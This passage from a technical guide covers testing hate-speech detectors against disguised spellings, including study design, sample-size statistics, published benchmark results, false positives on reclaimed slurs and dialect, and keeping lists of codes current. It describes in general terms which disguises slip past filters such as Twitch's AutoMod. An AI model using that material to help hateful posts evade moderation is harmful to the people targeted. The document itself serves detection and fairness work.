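If the corrector had wrongly chosen "hate", the normalised copy would read "We love hate beach" and might score above 0.80. A rule that automatically removed any message with one high score would then delete a harmless post about the beach. If a moderator reviewed messages whose two scores disagreed, they would see "hte" in the original and leave the post up.

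## Testing the detector and keeping it current

A pipeline that keeps several copies of each message takes more resources to run than a simple one, so a designer needs to know whether it catches more disguised hate and whose messages it wrongly flags. Earlier comparisons of cleaning steps don't show this, because they averaged results over ordinary messages, few of which were disguised. A better test changes only the cleaning and reports results for disguised messages separately.

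### Changing one step at a time

The designer picks one model, divides the labelled messages once into training, validation and test sets, and trains the model on differently cleaned versions of the same messages. Six cleaning steps have 64 on-off combinations, but 14 versions show most of the important effects: the raw text, the text after all six steps, six versions that add one step to the raw text, and six that leave one step out of the full pipeline. A step's effect can depend on the others. Deleting digits, for instance, may seriously harm detection on raw text but do very little harm after another step has turned the digits back into letters.

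Each version needs its own training run, unless the designer plans to put a new step in front of an existing detector without retraining it. Neural networks turn out slightly different each time they are trained, even on identical data. Training each version about five times shows whether two versions differ more than two runs of the same version.

Cleaning can also push all of a detector's scores up or down. If every version uses the same threshold, recall may rise only because the detector flags more messages of every kind. The designer can prevent this by setting each version's threshold on the validation set so that all versions flag the same share of ordinary harmless messages, for example 1%.

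The test messages fall into six groups:

| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Coded spelling | "We h@te you people" | "Stop calling her stup*d" |
| Innocent error | "We hate you poeple" | "We love hte beach" |
| Neither | "We hate you people" | "We love the beach" |

Each of the three hateful groups has its own recall figure, and each of the three harmless groups has its own false positive rate, the share of its messages that the detector flags. If deleting symbols lowers recall only for coded spellings, the step is probably destroying disguised words. If recall falls in all three hateful groups, the step is also removing something the detector needs in ordinary messages. If a spelling corrector raises the false positive rate for messages with innocent errors, it is probably turning typos into insults.

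Two people should sort the messages independently, working from the original text, before they see any scores. If they can't tell whether a spelling is a disguise or a typing error, they should put the message in a separate group, because putting it in one of the six would make the comparison less clear.

### How many disguised messages the test needs

Suppose a new step raises recall on disguised hateful messages from 70% to 75%. If the designer tested the old and new versions on different sets of messages, each set would need about 1,250 disguised hateful messages for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

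Testing both versions on the same messages takes far fewer, because only the messages whose result changes carry information about the difference. If g is the share that the new version newly catches and l the share that it newly misses, the number needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (g + l) / (g − l)²

where 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. All three rows below describe a five-point gain.

| Newly caught | Newly missed | Disguised hateful messages needed |
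|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 785 |

A step that changes many results in both directions therefore needs a larger test than one that mostly helps. A pilot with 100 messages gives a first estimate of g and l.

McNemar's test then checks whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. It calculates (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of messages gained and c is the number lost. If the result is above 3.84, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If 470 messages produce 47 gains and 24 losses, the result is about 7.5, so the improvement is probably real. By comparison, the gain Gong and colleagues found on racist tweets may have rested on only 47 tweets.

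Each of the six steps tested could produce a false result by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by six, which raises the number of messages needed from 470 to about 730. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (Aggarwal and Zesch, 2022) uses both McNemar's test and this correction.

Random sampling rarely yields that many disguised messages. If one message in 200 is hateful and 4% of the hateful ones contain a coded spelling, people would have to read about 2.35 million messages to find 470. Most researchers therefore create disguised messages or search for existing ones.

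### Choosing which words to alter

The easiest way to test a detector is to take plainly spelled hateful messages and have a program misspell them. Aggarwal and Zesch showed that the result depends heavily on which words the program alters. They asked three people to imagine trying to get 100 hateful tweets past a detector and to mark the three words in each tweet that they would change first. A program then used a ranking based on these choices to alter at most one word in each test message. For comparison, it also altered random words, words from ready-made lists, the words that most influenced a trained model's output, and every word of more than three letters.

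The table gives the average relative loss in F1 on one collection of tweets, across 12 kinds of alteration and detectors ranging from logistic regression to a small version of BERT.

| What the program altered | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word that people would choose | 13% |
| One word that mattered most to a trained model | 13% |
| One word from ready-made lists of hateful terms | 11% |
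| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word of any kind | 3% |

Aggarwal and Zesch conclude that altering every word overstates the harm and altering a random word understates it. On this collection, the understatement was much larger. The overstatement may be larger elsewhere. On three other collections, altering every word lowered detection scores by 26% to 35%, while altering the words that mattered most to a trained model lowered them by 10% to 16%. Aggarwal and Zesch had no data on which words people would choose to alter in those collections.

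The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain. The test set held about 2,500 tweets, of which roughly 150 were hateful, so the gap between 13% and 11% may be due to chance. Three people imagining themselves as haters are also an imperfect substitute for people who write such posts. Still, a designer who can get only machine-made test data should alter the word that a person would disguise and leave the other words unchanged.

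Cleaning can also make an alteration harmless before the text reaches the detector. Alternating capitals reduced F1 by only 1% to 4%, because most of the systems lower-cased their input. A test set full of such changes would overstate a detector's robustness, because a single cleaning step removes them.

### Using spellings that people wrote

*NoisyHate* uses spelling variants found on social media instead of machine-made misspellings, but inserts them into other people's sentences. The researchers started with about two million public comments and removed web addresses, special characters and numbers, along with sentences containing non-standard words. In each remaining toxic comment, they found the word that most affected a BERT detector's classification and replaced it with a variant found online. Crowd workers compared each of the resulting 2,120 sentences with its plain version, and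 1,339 passed the check.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the plain comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. A BERT model caught only 55.7% of the altered comments.

The collection's 1,339 sentences are enough to detect a five-point change in recall, but they are all toxic comments, so they can't be used to measure false positives. The sentences are also tidier than real posts, because the researchers removed the slang and misspellings that would normally surround a disguised word. That probably makes the disguised words easier to correct from context. The crowd workers made the collection even easier by rejecting more than 30% of the variants with missing letters or special characters, but only about 11% of those whose capitals spell a second word, such as "repubLIEcans".

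### Hand-written tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of short sentences that each test one ability of a detector. The team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then chose 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team dropped those that caused disagreement, along with others built on the same pattern, which left 3,728 sentences.

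Five of the tests contain altered spellings, such as swapped letters, missing letters, or digits in place of letters. The table pools these five and compares them with the other 13 hateful tests.

| Detector | Caught, altered spelling (760 sentences) | Caught, other hateful sentences (1,803) | Harmless sentences flagged (1,165) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 57% | 83% | 64% |
| BERT, second training set | 47% | 73% | 52% |
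| Perspective, December 2020 | 76% | 95% | 52% |

All three detectors caught a smaller share of the sentences with altered spellings, by 19 to 26 points. Those sentences may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the gap may not be due to spelling alone. Testing the detectors on a plainly spelled version of each sentence as well would isolate the effect of the spelling. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) allows this comparison for Chinese by pairing each original message with visually altered versions that people can still read. It also marks the words that determine the correct label.

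HateCheck also provides less evidence than its number of sentences suggests. Before the final selection, 3,495 of its 3,901 sentences came from 460 templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with different groups or slurs. A detector that fails on one version of a template will often fail on the others. At an average of 7.6 sentences per template, the 760 altered sentences would come from only about 100 templates. A significance test should therefore treat each template as one unit.

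Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on a test shows only that the detector lacks one particular weakness. They recommend using the tests alongside real messages, which seems right for coded spellings too. Real disguised posts give the most credible estimate of recall, machine-made ones can make the sample large enough, and hand-written sentences help locate the detector's faults. A single score pooled from all three would not show how well the detector handles any one of them.

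Tests written for English don't transfer directly to other writing systems. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

### Results for Korean and for Twitch

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* introduced KOTOX, a collection built from 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences. A program disguised each pair in three ways. The error rates in the last section are for HateBERT, a BERT model adapted to abusive language. They range from 27% for sound-based respellings to 36% for inserted symbols and emojis.

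These error rates come from a detector that had already trained on disguised text. They also don't measure each kind of alteration separately, because every sentence contained at least two kinds and each error counted against every kind in the sentence. A designer who wants to rank disguises by difficulty should apply only one kind to each sentence.

The study's clearest result is that training a detector on disguised text improves its performance on such text without making it worse on plain text. After training on plain text, XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, had an F1 of 95.1 out of 100 on plain sentences but only 53.7 on disguised ones. After training on disguised text, it scored 96.3 on plain sentences and 89.6 on disguised ones. However, the same program disguised the training and test sentences, so 89.6 is probably too optimistic for disguises that people invent themselves.

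In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter that the live-streaming platform Twitch offers its streamers. They set up private streams and sent in more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments and 16% of the harmless ones.

Most of the misses had nothing to do with spelling. A language model found no swear words in 89.8% of the hateful comments that got through. AutoMod caught only 6% to 7% of the hateful comments in two collections of veiled hate. When the researchers took 110 missed comments and replaced the name of a group with a slur, AutoMod blocked all of them. Better normalisation would therefore have done little to change the 22% figure.

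The researchers tested each kind of disguise separately by having GPT-4o alter 50 offensive phrases in six ways. AutoMod blocked every unaltered phrase, but for some kinds of alteration it blocked as few as 4%. It nearly always caught variants of certain very common slurs, however. The results for each kind of alteration are rough because the test used only 50 phrases, but a fall from 100% to 4% is too large to be chance.

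### Messages the detector should leave alone

A change that catches more disguised hate may also flag more people who have done nothing wrong. If those people belong to a small group, the overall false positive rate will barely change. The designer should therefore test each version of the text cleaning on separate sets of harmless messages from the groups most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

People who quote abuse to oppose it and people who have reclaimed a slur are two such groups. HateCheck includes messages of both kinds, and the table shows how often three detectors wrongly flagged them.

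| Harmless sentence | BERT, first training set | BERT, second training set | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to oppose it | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Refers to hate to oppose it | 71% | 70% | 82% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | 79% | 41% | 16% |

Of the three detectors, Perspective was the best at catching altered spellings, but it also most often mislabelled sentences opposing hate as hateful. A designer who measured only recall would have missed these errors. The test sentences are deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't measure how often a real platform wrongly removes posts by people who oppose hate.

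AutoMod also flagged harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's rules allow some of these words in an empowering sense, so Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless educational or empowering sentences using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

More recent systems also struggle with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested Perspective and eight systems based on language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa. Nearly all did worse than chance on the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its developers designed it for chatbot conversations,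 not social media posts.

The annotators had an advantage over the systems because they were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group. A detector that reads only the text often can't determine this. Better spelling correction won't help with that, and it could make detection worse by restoring a masked slur.

Chance and Chang also show why F1 alone can mislead. They instructed ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, to treat reclaimed language as allowed. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because its scores fell for reclaimed and derogatory posts alike. The model was not much better at telling the two apart, and the lower scores would make it miss more real abuse.

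People who write in dialect face a different risk, since a corrector may treat their normal spelling as a mistake. "Finna", which means "about to" in African American English, is one letter away from "Fiona". Dees (2025), in *Language, Identity, and Bias*, ran a detector on 1.1 million tweets in this dialect and hand-labelled about 500 tweets from each of the detector's three categories. Of those the detector had classified as hateful, 22% were hateful, 44% were offensive but not hateful, and 34% were neither.

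That 22% is the detector's precision, not its false positive rate. Calculating that rate requires the number of tweets the detector called hateful. If it called 2% of the 1.1 million tweets hateful, for example, about 17,000 would be wrongly labelled, or about 1.6% of the total. A fair comparison between dialects would also need a sample of other tweets, labelled in the same way. Dees was the only annotator, and a second might have distinguished offensive from hateful tweets differently.

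HateCheck has no test for people writing in a second language, so a designer has to build one from harmless messages by learners. Even a small set is useful. If the detector flags none of 300 messages, its actual false positive rate is probably below 1% (the general rule for this upper limit is three divided by the number of messages). The set should also include surnames. Aggarwal and Zesch mention Richard Gaywood, whose name broke a platform's rules because it contains the word "gay".

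Published error rates cannot replace these local tests, because a detector's error rate changes with the text it is used on. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless messages in a collection of long comments, but 42.3% in a collection of short posts. On the short posts, the five services' rates ranged from 41% to 77%. Results also varied by the group discussed. One service labelled 385 of 400 messages about Jewish people as toxic when only 200 were, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

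### Testing on newer messages

A random split puts messages from the same week into both training and test sets, so the training data often already includes the latest spellings in the test set. In use, the detector will only process messages newer than its training data. A more realistic test is to train the detector on messages from January to June, set the threshold on July's and test on those from August and September.

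Everything else built from text must also use only text from before the end of June, including the corrector's word frequencies, the embeddings and the list of protected codes. Otherwise, information about new spellings leaks into the test. The designer can then report recall separately for coded spellings that never occurred in the training messages, which is the best available estimate of how the detector will handle new spellings next month.

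Comparing this result with the result on a random split of the same size shows roughly how fast the detector becomes outdated. If recall is 75% on the random split and 62% on the later months, new language may explain much of the difference. News events and changes in who uses the platform could also contribute, so the designer should read the missed messages before attributing the drop to spelling.

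The newer messages must include some that the detector didn't flag, and the people who label them must not have seen its output. In the last section's example, a detector missed 1,500 hateful messages among 986,550 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain only one or two. Sampling heavily from messages with unusual spellings, user reports or scores just below the threshold, and lightly from the rest, is more efficient. Each message then needs a weight. If reviewers read one in ten of the suspicious messages and one in 1,000 of the others, a miss in the first group counts as ten and a miss in the second as 1,000.

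A fixed test set is still useful because it shows whether an update has broken something that used to work, and it reveals unannounced changes to a hosted model. But it becomes easier for detectors over time. *NoisyHate* retested four disguised sentences that earlier studies had used against Perspective. They originally scored between 7% and 27%, but in 2022 they scored between 55% and 88%. Perspective still missed a third of the altered comments in NoisyHate, but a test using only those four sentences would have suggested that disguises hardly mattered.

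Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples that resemble the tests a detector failed. This may well fix the weakness, but the detector may instead learn only the templates used in those examples. Developers can find out only by testing it on sentences built on new patterns.

### Finding new spellings and retiring old ones

One way programs can find new coded spellings in recent messages is to search by sound, as in the adapted Soundex method of Le and colleagues. This finds respellings of words already on a list, but it also produces false matches, such as "maim" and "mam". It can't find an acronym like "YWNRU", which sounds nothing like the slogan it stands for.

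A search by context, like that of Ali and colleagues, can find acronyms and codewords, but it needs enough occurrences to learn from and also returns many harmless words. A string that turns up in both searches is worth checking first. Repeating the searches every month and looking only at strings whose use has grown keeps the list short enough for people to check.

Reviewers should see each candidate in perhaps 20 recent messages, since a word alone rarely shows how people use it. They need to decide what it means, whether it has other common meanings and how many of the messages are hateful. General crowd workers may not be enough for this. For *NoisyHate*, the researchers discarded nearly a fifth of the sentences because workers failed to identify the altered word, even with the plain version in front of them. Codes from small forums need reviewers who study those forums, and reviewers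 who know the relevant dialects can recognise words that only look like codes.

A confirmed spelling with one clear meaning can go into the normalisation rules. An ambiguous one belongs on the protected list, and labelled examples of each meaning should go into the next round of training. Access to these lists should be limited, because they show which spellings the filter recognises.

Maintainers also have to remove codes from the list when their use changes, as it did with the triple parentheses. Regularly sampling messages that contain a code can reveal such a shift. Suppose that 60% of messages with a certain code were hateful last year, but only 16 of 200 sampled now are. The estimated current share is 8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 13%.

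When only 8% of messages containing the code are hateful, the program should stop replacing it with an insult, because more than nine out of ten replacements would put abuse into a harmless message. The code may still be a weak clue. If 1% of all messages are hateful, a message containing the code is eight times as likely to be hateful as the average message, and a detector trained on recent examples can use that along with the rest of the text. Once the share falls to about 1%, the code is an ordinary word and needs no special treatment.

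A neutral word can also turn into an insult, so the monthly search should cover dictionary words as well as strange strings. Retired codes should stay on file with their dates and old meanings. Moderators may need them to understand an old post, and reviewers will recognise a code more quickly if it comes back.
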